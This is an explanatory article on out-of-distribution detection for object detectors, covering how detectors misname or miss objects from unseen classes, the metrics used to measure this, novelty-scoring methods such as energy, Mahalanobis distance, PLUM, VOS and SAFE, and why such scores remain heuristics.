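# Out-of-distribution detection for object detectors and guarantees on unseen object classes

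## What happens when an object detector meets a class it was not trained on?

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and researchers apply them to medical images. Developers train a detector on images in which annotators have drawn a box around every object from a short list of classes chosen beforehand. PASCAL VOC, a widely used dataset, has 20 classes, and the larger COCO has 80. The classes on the list are the detector's known classes, also called in-distribution (ID) classes. Every other class is an unseen class, and an object from an unseen class is called an unknown object or an out-of-distribution (OOD) object.

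An object detector can only assign labels from the classes it was trained on. For example, a street detector trained on cars, trucks, buses, bicycles, pedestrians and traffic signs has no label for a camel walking down the road.

### From the image to the boxes

Much of the research on unknown objects uses Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. A deep network called the backbone first turns the camera image into a coarse grid of feature vectors, each of which summarises the look of one patch and its surroundings. A small second network, the region proposal network, then uses the grid to propose rectangles that may contain an object, and gives each an "objectness" score. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) explains that this network is class-agnostic, meaning that it separates objects from background without deciding what the objects are. A camel is large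 and stands out against the road, so it has a fair chance of getting several overlapping proposals.

In the second stage the box head takes the features inside each proposal, corrects the position of the rectangle, and divides a probability of 1 among the known classes and one extra class, "background". With *N* known classes the sum is

p + p(class 1) + … + p(class N) = 1.

If a detector was not trained on camels, its box head cannot assign any probability to "camel". Any probability it does not assign to the background must go to the classes it was trained on, such as cars and pedestrians.

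Two filters then reduce the roughly one thousand candidate boxes to the final detections. The first, the confidence threshold, discards every box whose class probability is too low. Developers commonly pick the threshold that gives the best accuracy on test images of the known classes. The second, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. When several boxes of one class overlap heavily, it keeps the most confident one and deletes the others.

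A detector with a background class can still report an unknown object as a known class when the background has the higher probability. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) points out that at test time these detectors use each class probability on its own and do not compare it with the background's, because the background often gets the higher probability even when the region holds a known object. With a low enough threshold, a detector that was not trained on camels can therefore label one a pedestrian with probability 0.4, even though it gave the background 0.5.

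One-stage detectors such as YOLO and RetinaNet skip region proposals and predict boxes and class scores in a single pass over a dense grid of positions. Transformer detectors such as RT-DETR start from a set of query vectors, each of which yields at most one box, and are designed to work without duplicate removal.

### Misnamed, ignored or flagged

A detector that was not trained on camels may label one "pedestrian" with a score of 0.81. In *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a driving detector labels a deer as a pedestrian with high confidence, and in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022), a zebra is labelled as a horse. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) traces the overconfidence to the training objective. Training minimises errors on known classes, on the assumption that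 later images will be of the same kind, and nothing in that objective makes the boundary between "pedestrian" and "not pedestrian" conservative where there are no training examples.

The detector may also give the camel no box at all, making it an ignored object. The proposal network may not produce a usable rectangle for it, or the box head may score every known class below the threshold. If a handler walks close beside the camel and both boxes are labeled "pedestrian", the last filter, non-maximum suppression, may delete the camel's box as a duplicate. *Why Object Detectors Fail* (Miller, Goode and colleagues, 2022) classifies missed objects by five mechanisms, each tied to the component that failed.

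The outcome one would want is a box around the camel with a warning that it belongs to no known class. An ordinary detector cannot produce this, so researchers add a novelty score, a number computed for each detection and compared with a second threshold, separate from the confidence threshold. If the score falls on the wrong side, the system flags the object as unknown. If it does not, the camel passes as a pedestrian, which is a missed novelty. The opposite mistake, a real pedestrian flagged as unknown, is a false alarm. Since the score needs a detection to work on, it can flag the camel only after the detector has mistaken it for something on the list. (Some detectors instead look for unknown objects directly.)

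Whether it is worse to misclassify an unknown object or to miss it depends on how the detections are used. A car can still brake correctly if its detector labels a camel as a pedestrian, but if the detector misses the camel, it gives the car no reason to brake. In a wildlife count, however, the same mislabeling would be a serious error. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) treats both failures as safety-critical and argues that overlooking an unknown object can be as hazardous as misclassifying it.

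### Why detectors ignore objects that nobody labelled

Part of the cause is how detectors are trained. Annotators of street images draw boxes around cars and pedestrians and leave everything else unlabeled. Du, Wang and colleagues list billboards, traffic cones, overbridges, street lights, buildings and trees among the unlabeled objects in BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos.

During training, the software compares each candidate rectangle with the annotators' boxes, usually by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A rectangle that overlaps a labelled car enough becomes an example of a car, and one that matches no labelled box becomes an example of background, whatever it contains. If no annotator boxed a dog on the pavement, then each time the network gives the dog a high objectness score, training counts an error and adjusts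 the weights to lower that score. Training also teaches the box head to classify the dog as background. Joseph and colleagues describe such objects as "explicitly learned as background".

No camel appeared in the street images, so no training step lowered the detector's scores for camels. But camels share legs, fur and a general outline with the unlabelled dogs, so learning to suppress scores for the dogs probably lowers scores for camels to some degree. How much has to be measured, but the suppression is clearly incomplete, since detectors trained this way still misname unknown objects. Dhamija and colleagues find this unsurprising. A detector should reject infinitely many classes and no dataset can include samples of them all, so they call it unrealistic to rely on the background class to catch those missing from its training data.

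Reducing one of these failures therefore increases the other. Suppressing objects outside the class list more strongly would make the detector ignore some camels it now mislabels, and lowering the confidence threshold would make it mislabel some it now ignores, but neither change would make it flag a camel as unknown.

### What counts as unknown

Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, count an object as unknown if its class was not seen or not labelled in training. A traffic cone that appears in a thousand training images but is never boxed is therefore unknown. Whether a picture contains an unknown object depends on the detector's label list as well as the pixels. An elephant is unknown to a detector trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC but known to one trained on COCO, which has an elephant class. A single street scene may contain three known cars and one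 unknown deer, which is why Du and colleagues ask whether the object in each box is unknown.

Detecting a known class under new conditions is a separate problem. A pedestrian in thick fog may look unlike anything in the training images, and the detector may well miss or mislabel her, but "pedestrian" is one of its classes and is still the correct label. The detector has no correct label for the camel. More training images taken in fog might fix the first problem, whereas the camel requires a new class or a flag. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, study known classes and describe how detectors become less effective under natural shifts in the images. Dhamija and colleagues also separate the two problems. They call unfamiliar views of known objects, such as objects in snow or rain, "unknown knowns" and leave them out of their main analysis. The two problems get mixed up in use because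 a novelty score that reacts to anything unusual may raise a false alarm on the pedestrian in fog.

### The first measurements of misnaming

Until 2020, the standard tests gave little idea of how often detectors misname unknown objects. Researchers ranked detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the known classes. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. A box on an unknown object lowers precision, but so does a box on a patch of wall, and mAP doesn't distinguish between the two errors. Dhamija and colleagues set out to measure errors on unknown objects separately, and Han and colleagues credit them with the first benchmark for doing so.

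Their study compared detectors that reject unwanted regions in different ways. Faster R-CNN has a background class. RetinaNet has none, but it scores each known class separately and can reject a region by rejecting every class. YOLOv2 first computes an objectness score, which its designers had presented as the probability that the region holds a known object. The paper's opening illustration shows detectors trained only on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, applied to pictures of elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, which are not among those classes. Faster R-CNN labelled one box "cow" with a score of 0.96 and another "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet labelled one "cow" with 0.77. YOLO's objectness score was also high for many unknown objects, so the authors prefer to interpret it as a score for objects in general. Joseph and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN handled unknown objects best of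 the three, and they based their own detector on it for that reason.

To put a number on the damage the paper introduced a metric called Wilderness Impact, which *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) writes as

WI = (closed-set precision ÷ open-set precision) − 1.

Closed-set precision is measured on test images of known classes. Open-set precision is measured after adding images with unknown objects, and every box on an unknown object counts as an error. That 2022 paper, for instance, takes the PASCAL VOC test set and adds 4,952 COCO images that contain none of the 20 VOC classes. Closed-set precision divided by open-set precision, minus one, equals the number of known-class boxes on unknown objects divided by the number of boxes in the closed-set test.

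*Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021) reports a Wilderness Impact of 0.065 for Faster R-CNN, with the threshold set so that the detector finds 80% of the known objects. This means six or seven boxes on unknown objects for every hundred boxes in the closed-set test. In the same table, Faster R-CNN mistakes 13,286 unknown objects for known ones. ORE, the detector of Joseph and colleagues, has an explicit "unknown" label and makes about 40% fewer of these mistakes (7,995), with a Wilderness Impact of 0.048. The usual metric, mAP on known classes, does not show this difference, since it is 55.95 for Faster R-CNN and 56.02 for ORE.

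Both numbers grow when the test set contains more unknown objects, because neither is a rate per unknown object, so they can be compared only within one benchmark. Neither penalizes a detector for ignoring an unknown object such as a camel. That fits the view of Dhamija and colleagues that a detector should find the known objects and ignore the rest, but it makes both numbers poor guides for anyone who needs unknown objects to be reported.

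### AUROC and FPR95

Two other metrics, borrowed from image classification, measure how well a novelty score separates detections of known objects from detections of unknown ones. In a hypothetical test, 20 detections are of known objects and five are of unknown objects, and all 25 are ranked from most to least familiar.

| Unknown object, with the label it received | Known-class detections ranked as more familiar (of 20) | Accepted as known? |
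|---|---|---|
| Camel, "pedestrian" | 12 | yes |
| Billboard, "truck" | 17 | yes |
| Traffic cone, "pedestrian" | 19 | no |
| Goat, "bicycle" | 20 | no |
| Deer, "pedestrian" | 20 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known-class detection ranks as more familiar than a random unknown one. The 20 known and 5 unknown detections form 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The known detection ranks as more familiar in 12 + 17 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 88 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random ranking would give about 0.5.

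FPR95 is the percentage of unknown detections that pass a threshold set so that 95% of known-class detections pass, so lower is better. Here, the threshold passes 19 of the 20 known-class detections and two of the five unknown ones, the camel and the billboard, so the FPR95 is 40%.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", but "positive" here means "accepted as known", so FPR95 is the share of unknown-object detections that the system fails to flag, rather than the rate of false alarms. The false-alarm rate is not part of the figure because the threshold fixes it at 5% of known-object detections. Where unknown objects are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If a street detector makes 1,000 detections of known objects and five of unknown ones, the same FPR95 would mean 50 false alarms and three correct flags.

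AUROC and FPR95 both exclude objects for which the detector predicts no box. If the test images contained ten more camels and the detector missed them all, the AUROC would stay at 0.88 and the FPR95 at 40%. Montoya and colleagues illustrate this with an image in which the detector misses the camels, so the metrics cover only a mistaken detection of a car.

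## How are novelty scores for detected objects computed?

To classify the object in a box, a detector first computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what the box contains. From this vector it computes one number for each class. Novelty scores are computed from either the feature vector or the class numbers. The simplest scores need only the trained detector, while others need another pass over the training images or extra training. Developers normally have no unknown objects with which to set the threshold for flagging an object as unknown, so they use known objects, commonly setting it so that 95% of them are accepted as known, as in FPR95.

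### Scores from the class outputs

The class numbers, or logits, can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Writing f₁, f₂ and so on for the logits,

p(class k) = exp(fₖ) ÷ (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …).

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the softmax probabilities a detector assigns to the classes for a box. In a detector such as Faster R-CNN, this is essentially the confidence score the detector already reports, so a threshold on MSP amounts to a second, higher confidence threshold. Boxes that score above the first threshold but below the second count as unknown.

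Energy, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes for image classifiers, keeps the total that softmax divides away:

E = −T × log(exp(f₁/T) + exp(f₂/T) + …).

T is a constant, the temperature. With T = 1 the energy is minus the "log-sum-exp" of the logits. Large logits give a low energy, so low energy counts as familiar. Suppose a detector has three classes and outputs these logits for two boxes:

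| Logits | Top probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.9988 | 8.0 | −8.0 |
| 3, −4, −5 | 0.9988 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

Every logit in the second row is 5 lower than the one above it. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are identical, but the log-sum-exp drops by 5. If the first box holds a pedestrian and the second a camel, no MSP threshold can separate them, but any energy threshold between −8 and −3 can. The 2020 paper gives a similar example with real images. A familiar image and a picture of a house number, which is unknown to that classifier, have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

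The two scores are related by

log MSP = largest logit − log-sum-exp,

which comes to about −0.0012 in both rows of the table. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), which deals with sorting users' requests by intent, presents this identity as a proof that energy is the better score. What it proves is that MSP discards the overall level of the logits. Whether that level is lower for unknown objects is an empirical matter.

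*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect rare kinds of box to have high energy. By the definition of conditional probability, p(class given box) = p(class and box) ÷ p(box). Softmax is also a fraction, so *VOS* uses its denominator as a stand-in for p(box), the density of such boxes in the training data, up to an unknown factor. Energy rises as this denominator falls. The match is loose, though, because ordinary classifier training constrains only the class probability, which doesn't change when the top and bottom of the softmax fraction are multiplied by the same number.

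For detectors, the same authors compute the energy of each box by summing over the known classes. Neither MSP nor energy requires retraining, and both need only data on known objects to set the threshold. MSP relies on an unknown object's probability being spread over several classes or the background. For energy to work, the object must match every known class weakly, even if one class matches much better than the others.

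MSP and energy are also designed for a softmax output. Du, Gozum and colleagues (2022) point out in *SIREN* that they do not apply directly to Deformable DETR, a transformer detector that gives each class its own yes-or-no output. They prefer scores based on feature vectors, which every such detector has.

### Distances between feature vectors

The feature vector usually comes from the penultimate layer, just before the logits. A developer runs the detector over its training images, collects the vectors of the known objects, and later measures how far a new box's vector lies from them.

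For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer computes the mean vector μₖ of each known class and a single covariance matrix C, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. The squared distance of a vector z to the nearest class is

d² = the smallest value, over all classes k, of (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where known objects vary a lot. Suppose the vectors had two uncorrelated entries with variances of 4 and 0.25. A box 2 units from a class mean along the first entry would have d² = 2² ÷ 4 = 1, while a box 2 units away along the second would have d² = 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16. Similarly, if pedestrians vary widely in colour but hardly at all in outline, an odd outline is stronger evidence than an odd colour that the box contains something else, such as a camel.

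The formula suits data in which each class has a Gaussian distribution, which forms an elliptical cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. Nearest-neighbour distance does not require this. It keeps the individual training vectors, scales them and the new vector to length 1, and measures the distance from the new vector to its k-th closest training vector. Du, Gozum and colleagues set k to 10. With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training example could give a camel a low novelty score.

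Neither distance requires changing the detector, although nearest-neighbour distance requires storing and searching a bank of training vectors. Both assume that the network maps unknown objects to regions with few known objects, so neither flags a camel as novel if its vector falls among those of pedestrians.

### PLUM

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) adapts the Mahalanobis distance to detected boxes. Its score, PLUM, does not change the detector's weights or detections. It needs no examples of unknown objects, no second model, and only one run of the detector on each test image.

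PLUM reads its features from the last stage of the backbone, before the layers used only to find and classify known objects. Lee and colleagues argue that training does nothing to make those later layers preserve the information that distinguishes an unknown object (the next section covers their comparison of layers). In a ResNet-50, a common backbone, the last stage outputs a grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The RoIAlign operation divides the box into 7 × 7 cells and interpolates the backbone's features for each cell. PLUM then averages the 49 cells into one vector of 2,048 numbers.

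Averaging deliberately discards the object's position within the box, because boxes rarely fit objects exactly and a slightly shifted box should get nearly the same score. In Faster R-CNN, PLUM uses the proposal rectangle from which the box head took its features, not the final, corrected one. Each backbone feature also summarises an area wider than its own position, so some of the camel's surroundings still influence its vector.

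Next, PLUM divides the vector by its length, which keeps the pattern of activation but not its overall strength. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8).

Lee and colleagues run the detector on its training images, keep every detection, and group the vectors by predicted class rather than by the annotators' labels. They compute the class means and the covariance from the even-numbered images only. A 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from the detections alone, so PLUM blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix, in proportions that a standard formula computes from the same data.

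PLUM then takes the distance to the nearest class mean and negates it, so a high score means the object is familiar. It searches all the classes, regardless of the predicted label. If the detector's classes included horses, a camel labelled "pedestrian" would get a low score only if it were far from the horse mean as well as the pedestrian mean.

The remaining steps deal with a complication that image classifiers do not have. Distances change with the size of a box, and also when the edge of the image cuts the object off. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial example that has equal numbers of small and large boxes. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown objects average 2 more at both sizes. A single threshold that accepts 95% of the known boxes is about 11.3. It rejects roughly 10%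 of the small known boxes and none of the large ones, and it misses practically all large unknown boxes because their distances are around 2. A separate threshold of about 1.6 for large boxes would flag nearly two thirds of the large unknown ones.

PLUM therefore sorts boxes into eight groups, according to their size level and whether they touch the edge of the image. There are four size levels, with boundaries at 112, 224 and 448, where size is the square root of the box's area in pixels.

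The odd-numbered training images supply the comparison. Half of them serve to fit a straight line in each group that predicts the score from the logarithm of the box's area. PLUM subtracts the line's prediction, which removes the effect of size that remains within a group. It then ranks the result against reference detections of the same group from the other half:

u = (1 + number of reference detections with an equal or lower score) ÷ (1 + number of reference detections).

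If a group had 99 reference detections and only two of them scored as low as the new box, u would be 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03, and a test that flags everything below 0.05 would flag the box. In the authors' illustration, a giraffe that the detector calls a horse with confidence 0.96 gets a u of 0.002, while an actual horse gets 0.92. They also show a failure, a zebra that looks enough like a horse to pass. The ranking corrects for the box, but PLUM still depends on the basic assumption of all distance scores, that the features of an unknown object lie away from those of every known class. (The ranks also support a bound on false alarms, which a later section covers.)

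### Training the detector to form tighter clusters

Distance scores work badly when the features of known classes do not form neat clusters. Du, Gozum and colleagues found that the penultimate-layer features of a standard Deformable DETR are highly irregular and do not fit a Gaussian for each class. Their method, SIREN, changes the training so that the features take on a shape that is easier to model.

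SIREN attaches a small network that compresses each object's feature vector to a shorter one, r, of length 1. The shorter vector has 16 entries for PASCAL VOC and 64 for BDD100K. Vectors of length 1 are points on a sphere, and for such data the counterpart of a round Gaussian cloud is the von Mises-Fisher distribution. Its density is

Z(κ) × exp(κ μᵀr),

where μ is the central direction of the class, its prototype, μᵀr is the cosine of the angle between the object and the prototype, κ sets how tightly the class clusters, and Z(κ) is a factor that makes the density add up to 1. With κ = 10, where SIREN starts, a vector that points exactly along the prototype has about 148 times the density of one 60 degrees away.

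For each training object, SIREN divides the density under the correct class by the sum of the densities under all the classes. It adds the negative logarithm of this fraction to the detector's usual losses. Reducing this extra loss turns each object's vector towards its own class's prototype and away from the others. Each update replaces the prototype with a weighted sum of the old prototype (95%) and the new object's vector (5%), rescaled to length 1. Training also fits a separate κ for each class, since some classes are more varied than others.

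At test time, SIREN scores a box by the highest density that any class assigns to it, or by its nearest-neighbour distance among the new vectors. The developer has to train the detector with the extra loss, but this requires only labelled known objects and no real or synthetic unknowns. SIREN assumes that once the known classes occupy small regions of the sphere, unknown objects will mostly fall outside them.

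### Training against invented unknowns

Other methods give the detector examples to contrast with known objects during training. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) generates artificial unknown objects as feature vectors rather than images.

During training, VOS keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each known class. It uses them to fit a Gaussian to each class, with a class mean and a shared covariance, as in the Mahalanobis distance. It then draws random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps as "virtual outliers" only those with a density below a small cut-off. In one dimension, a cut-off at three standard deviations would keep about 3 draws in 1,000. Because the Gaussian seldom produces anything much farther out, the virtual outliers lie around the edge of the class, where Du, Wang and colleagues want the boundary.

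The detector's last layer turns a virtual outlier into logits just as it does for a real object, and the logits give an energy. VOS adds a learned weight for each class to the energy's sum, because some classes have far more examples than others. A small network φ converts the energy E into a score

s = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(φ(E))),

which is close to 1 for familiar objects. If φ(E) is −2 the score is 0.88, and if it is 2 the score is 0.12. For known objects the training loss is −log s, which shrinks as s approaches 1. For virtual outliers it is −log(1 − s), which shrinks as s approaches 0. The developer adds the average of these losses to the usual detection losses with a chosen weight, so the training adjusts the whole detector along with φ. At test time s is the novelty score.

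VOS uses only labelled known objects, and it requires training the detector with the extra loss. It assumes that a Gaussian describes each class's features well enough to show where the class's edge is. It also assumes that a boundary learned at the edge of the known classes will leave real unknown objects outside, including ones whose features are nothing like the invented vectors.

Street video contains real unknown objects, such as the unlabelled billboards and street lights in BDD100K, and using them requires no extra labelling. Du and colleagues use them in STUD, a procedure from *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* that builds one artificial unknown for every labelled object in a frame. For a labelled car, for example, STUD collects region proposals with high enough objectness from nearby frames of the same video. It then ranks these proposals by energy and keeps a middle band, because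 the rest may be known objects or plain background.

The next step measures how much each remaining candidate differs from the car, using the squared distance between their encoded features. It then averages the candidates' feature vectors with weights that grow exponentially with this difference. If three candidates have differences of 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Most of the resulting vector comes from the candidate that differs most from the car, though the vector may not correspond to any single object in the video. Using candidates from several frames adds variety. The training loss is nearly the same as in VOS, but a single learned coefficient replaces the network φ.

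STUD needs video with labels for the known objects, and it trains the detector from scratch together with the score. It assumes that later unknown objects will resemble the unlabelled things in its training videos, at least in their features, but a weighted average of the features of billboards and street lights differs from the features of a camel. STUD also selects candidates using the energy score, which is still improving during training. Du and colleagues consider this an advantage because better energy scores lead to better candidates, but by the same logic, poor scores early in training would lead to poor candidates.

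*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) leaves the detector frozen and trains only a small separate network. It uses known objects in images with added noise as substitutes for unknown objects. For every training image, it computes how a change in each pixel would affect the detector's loss, then shifts every pixel by a fixed small amount in the direction that increases the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to attack neural networks. The noise doesn't move the objects, so *SAFE* uses the boxes that the detector drew on the clean image for both versions.

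The small network receives features from the backbone layers that Wilson and colleagues expect to react most to unusual input. A ResNet-50 has four layers in which a residual connection, a shortcut that carries earlier features forward, leads directly into batch normalisation. Residual connections tend to preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages and variances from the training data, so input with different statistics can produce abnormally large values. SAFE pools the features inside the box from each of the four layers and joins them into one vector. The small network learns to distinguish clean objects from perturbed ones using this vector, and its output, between 0 and 1, is the novelty score.

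SAFE therefore needs the training images and access to the detector's gradients, but no unknown objects and no retraining of the detector. It makes the least intuitive assumption of the group, which is that an unknown object, such as a camel, disturbs the four layers in much the same way as adversarial noise on a pedestrian does, even though an image of a camel in good light contains no such noise. Wilson and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

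### Outliers made with image generators

People can't look at outliers that exist only as feature vectors, but they can inspect outlier images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures from text. Du describes an early version of this approach for image classification, Dream-OOD. It first trains an image encoder to align its features with the text embeddings of the class names, which the diffusion model takes as input. It then picks points at the sparse edge of a class, samples around them, and uses the diffusion model to turn the samples into images. When the samples are only slightly spread out, the images for the class "jellyfish" still resemble jellyfish, but they look less like the class as the spread increases.

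Dream-OOD produces whole images, but a detector needs unknown objects in particular places within a scene. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) creates these by masking the box around each known object in a training image in turn and using Stable Diffusion to fill it with something else. Isaac-Medina and Breckon try two kinds of instruction. One inserts the class name into 20 templates that describe something impossible, such as a version of the object that is melting and re-forming. The other adds random noise to the text embedding of the class name.

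The detector trains on both the original and the altered images. Its region proposal network learns to propose the painted objects, which ordinary training would discourage. The layers that assign classes and correct the boxes do not train on these objects. A small network learns to separate painted from real objects by their energy, much as in VOS.

The amount of noise needs careful tuning. If there is too little, the generator produces a normal member of the class, and an ordinary bus, for example, enters the training data labelled "unknown". Too much noise can make the object disappear, as happened to a dog in one of the paper's examples. Isaac-Medina and Breckon acknowledge that the right amount depends on how different the real unknown objects will be, which a developer cannot know in advance. They tried five settings and reported the one that performed best.

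In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) use real kinds of objects as synthetic outliers. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and got a list of household items, animals and miscellaneous objects. They then used Stable Diffusion to paint these into street images, either in place of a known object or on an empty stretch of road.

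The generator sometimes fails to paint the requested object, so a second model, Grounding DINO, checks the result. Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, which takes class names as input. If the generator was meant to replace a car with a penguin, Grounding DINO searches that part of the image for both. If it finds a penguin, it supplies a tighter box. If it finds a car, the generator has painted another car, so the authors restore the original image and label. If it finds neither, they discard the box. For NuImages, a set of driving images, this procedure left 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 painted ones.

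Ilyas and colleagues add an "unknown" class to the detector instead of computing a separate novelty score. They fine-tune the detector on the altered images, so that it learns to find and label painted objects just as it does cars. Once trained, the detector runs without the two outside models. Unlike VOS and SAFE, which only score existing detections, a detector of this kind can draw a box around an object that an ordinary detector would ignore.

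Isaac-Medina and Breckon had decided against an extra class because real unknown objects might look quite different from the generated ones, and a detector trained this way might not recognise them. Ilyas and colleagues report that such training does carry over to real objects on the road. They mention earlier work in which it became less effective when the outliers did not resemble the test objects, but in their own experiments the accuracy of the boxes and labels mattered more than the number of painted objects or what they depicted.

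Both methods avoid collecting and labelling photographs of unknown objects, but they use image generators trained on huge collections of captioned pictures. These collections cover far more classes than the detector's list, and the detector learns about some of the extra classes from the generated objects. If "camel" is on ChatGPT's list, the detector trains on generated pictures of camels labelled "unknown", so flagging a real camel later is closer to ordinary recognition than to noticing something new.

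## Why are these scores heuristics rather than measures of novelty?

Most novelty scores use numbers that a detector learned to compute to tell its known classes apart, rather than to detect novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better formula cannot make up for this. A developer wants to know whether the object in a box belongs to a known class. MSP shows how undecided the network is between its known labels, and a distance score shows how unusual the object's features are. Indecision and unusual features often accompany novelty, but a novel object may show neither, and a known object may show both.

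Li and colleagues give the example of a network that has only learned to separate cars from trucks. It may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence if something about the dog happens to match the features it uses for trucks. Li and colleagues don't regard telling dogs from trucks as a hard task, since the two look nothing alike, but the network's training didn't require it to learn the difference.

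Nearly all their experiments use image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Most of these classifiers had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a standard photo dataset.

### Uncertainty about the label

Being unsure which known label is right is different from being unsure whether any of them is right. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label because they show several things, such as a keyboard and a mouse on one desk. Li and colleagues identified these photographs using human annotations and found that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other pictures of known classes. When they compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from outside the 1,000 known classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle on a street might cause a false alarm for the same reason.

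A network can also make the opposite error and be confident about an unknown object. When a small network trained to tell cars from trucks was shown pictures of dogs, it labelled them "truck" with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. Larger networks made similar mistakes with a collection of texture photographs. For the textures labelled "striped", every output score that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance.

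In tests on three sets of unknown images, 14 networks using MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, which is the share of unknown images they accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images. The averages for energy and two similar scores were all above 60%. Energy can in principle flag an object that received a confident label, but training on known classes does not ensure that the logits are low for everything else.

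### Unusual features

Distance scores fail if the network gives unknown objects the same features as known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The network could rely on features that dogs share to tell cats from vehicles. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

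A network with 1,000 classes has to learn many more distinctions than one with three. A linear probe, a simple classifier that draws one flat boundary through the feature space, can test whether these distinctions are enough to separate known images from unknown ones. The probe was trained on the features of four ImageNet networks, using examples of both known and unknown images, which an ordinary novelty score never has. It still made errors on new images from the same sets, especially when the unknown classes were close to the known ones.

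Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is a little too strong, because a curved boundary might separate images that a flat one cannot. The probe is still a demanding comparison, since it consistently did better than the best of six common novelty scores across their tests with larger networks.

A distance score can also miss a difference that a probe finds in the features, because the score includes variation from hundreds of irrelevant entries. Suppose a feature vector has 2,048 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 for known objects. The squared distance of a known object from its class mean is then about 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. If a camel differs from pedestrians by four standard deviations in one entry and not at all in the others, that difference adds about 16 to the squared distance, which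 is a quarter of the normal spread. In a vector of just 32 entries that included the relevant one, the normal spread would be 8, so the same difference would be twice the normal spread.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by reducing the features to the directions in which known and unknown images together vary most. They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions and kept whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, it closed nearly all of the gap to the probe. Keeping only the best result somewhat overstates the gain, and developers couldn't use this method in practice because it requires the unknown images.

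The directions chosen for one set of unknown images also did not suit the others. With one of the transformers, the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved results on that set but significantly worsened them on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. A developer who tunes a distance score to flag billboards as unknown might therefore make it worse at flagging camels.

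### From whole images to boxes

The argument also applies to detectors, because a detector's box head learns its features and logits in much the same way as a classifier. But the numbers do not carry over directly. A detector also trains on a background class, so its features have to separate known objects from at least some other things. However, it only scores unknown objects that it has mistaken for a known class. These unknown objects produce the outputs most similar to those of known objects, so they are harder to detect with scores that use the outputs.

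Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from detectors. They computed PLUM's distance at different layers of Faster R-CNN and kept the rest of the method the same, including the ranking of each box against others of similar size and position at the image edge. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over unknown objects from COCO and from OpenImages, another large collection of labelled photographs.

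| Layer | Trained on PASCAL VOC | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, stage 1 of 4 | 0.868 | 0.896 |
| Backbone, stage 2 | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| Backbone, stage 3 | 0.897 | 0.949 |
| Backbone, stage 4 | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| Feature pyramid | 0.823 | not measured |
| Box head, first layer | 0.602 | 0.882 |
| Box head, second layer | 0.650 | 0.866 |
| Class outputs | 0.769 | 0.841 |

The AUROC rises through the backbone and then drops in the feature pyramid, which combines the backbone's grids at several scales. On PASCAL VOC it falls from 0.930 at the end of the backbone to 0.602 in the first layer of the box head. In Deformable DETR it falls further, from 0.929 in the backbone to 0.488 in the decoder, which produces its boxes. Lee and colleagues took PLUM's features from the backbone because they reasoned that later layers need not preserve what distinguishes an unknown object, and both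 drops fit that reasoning.

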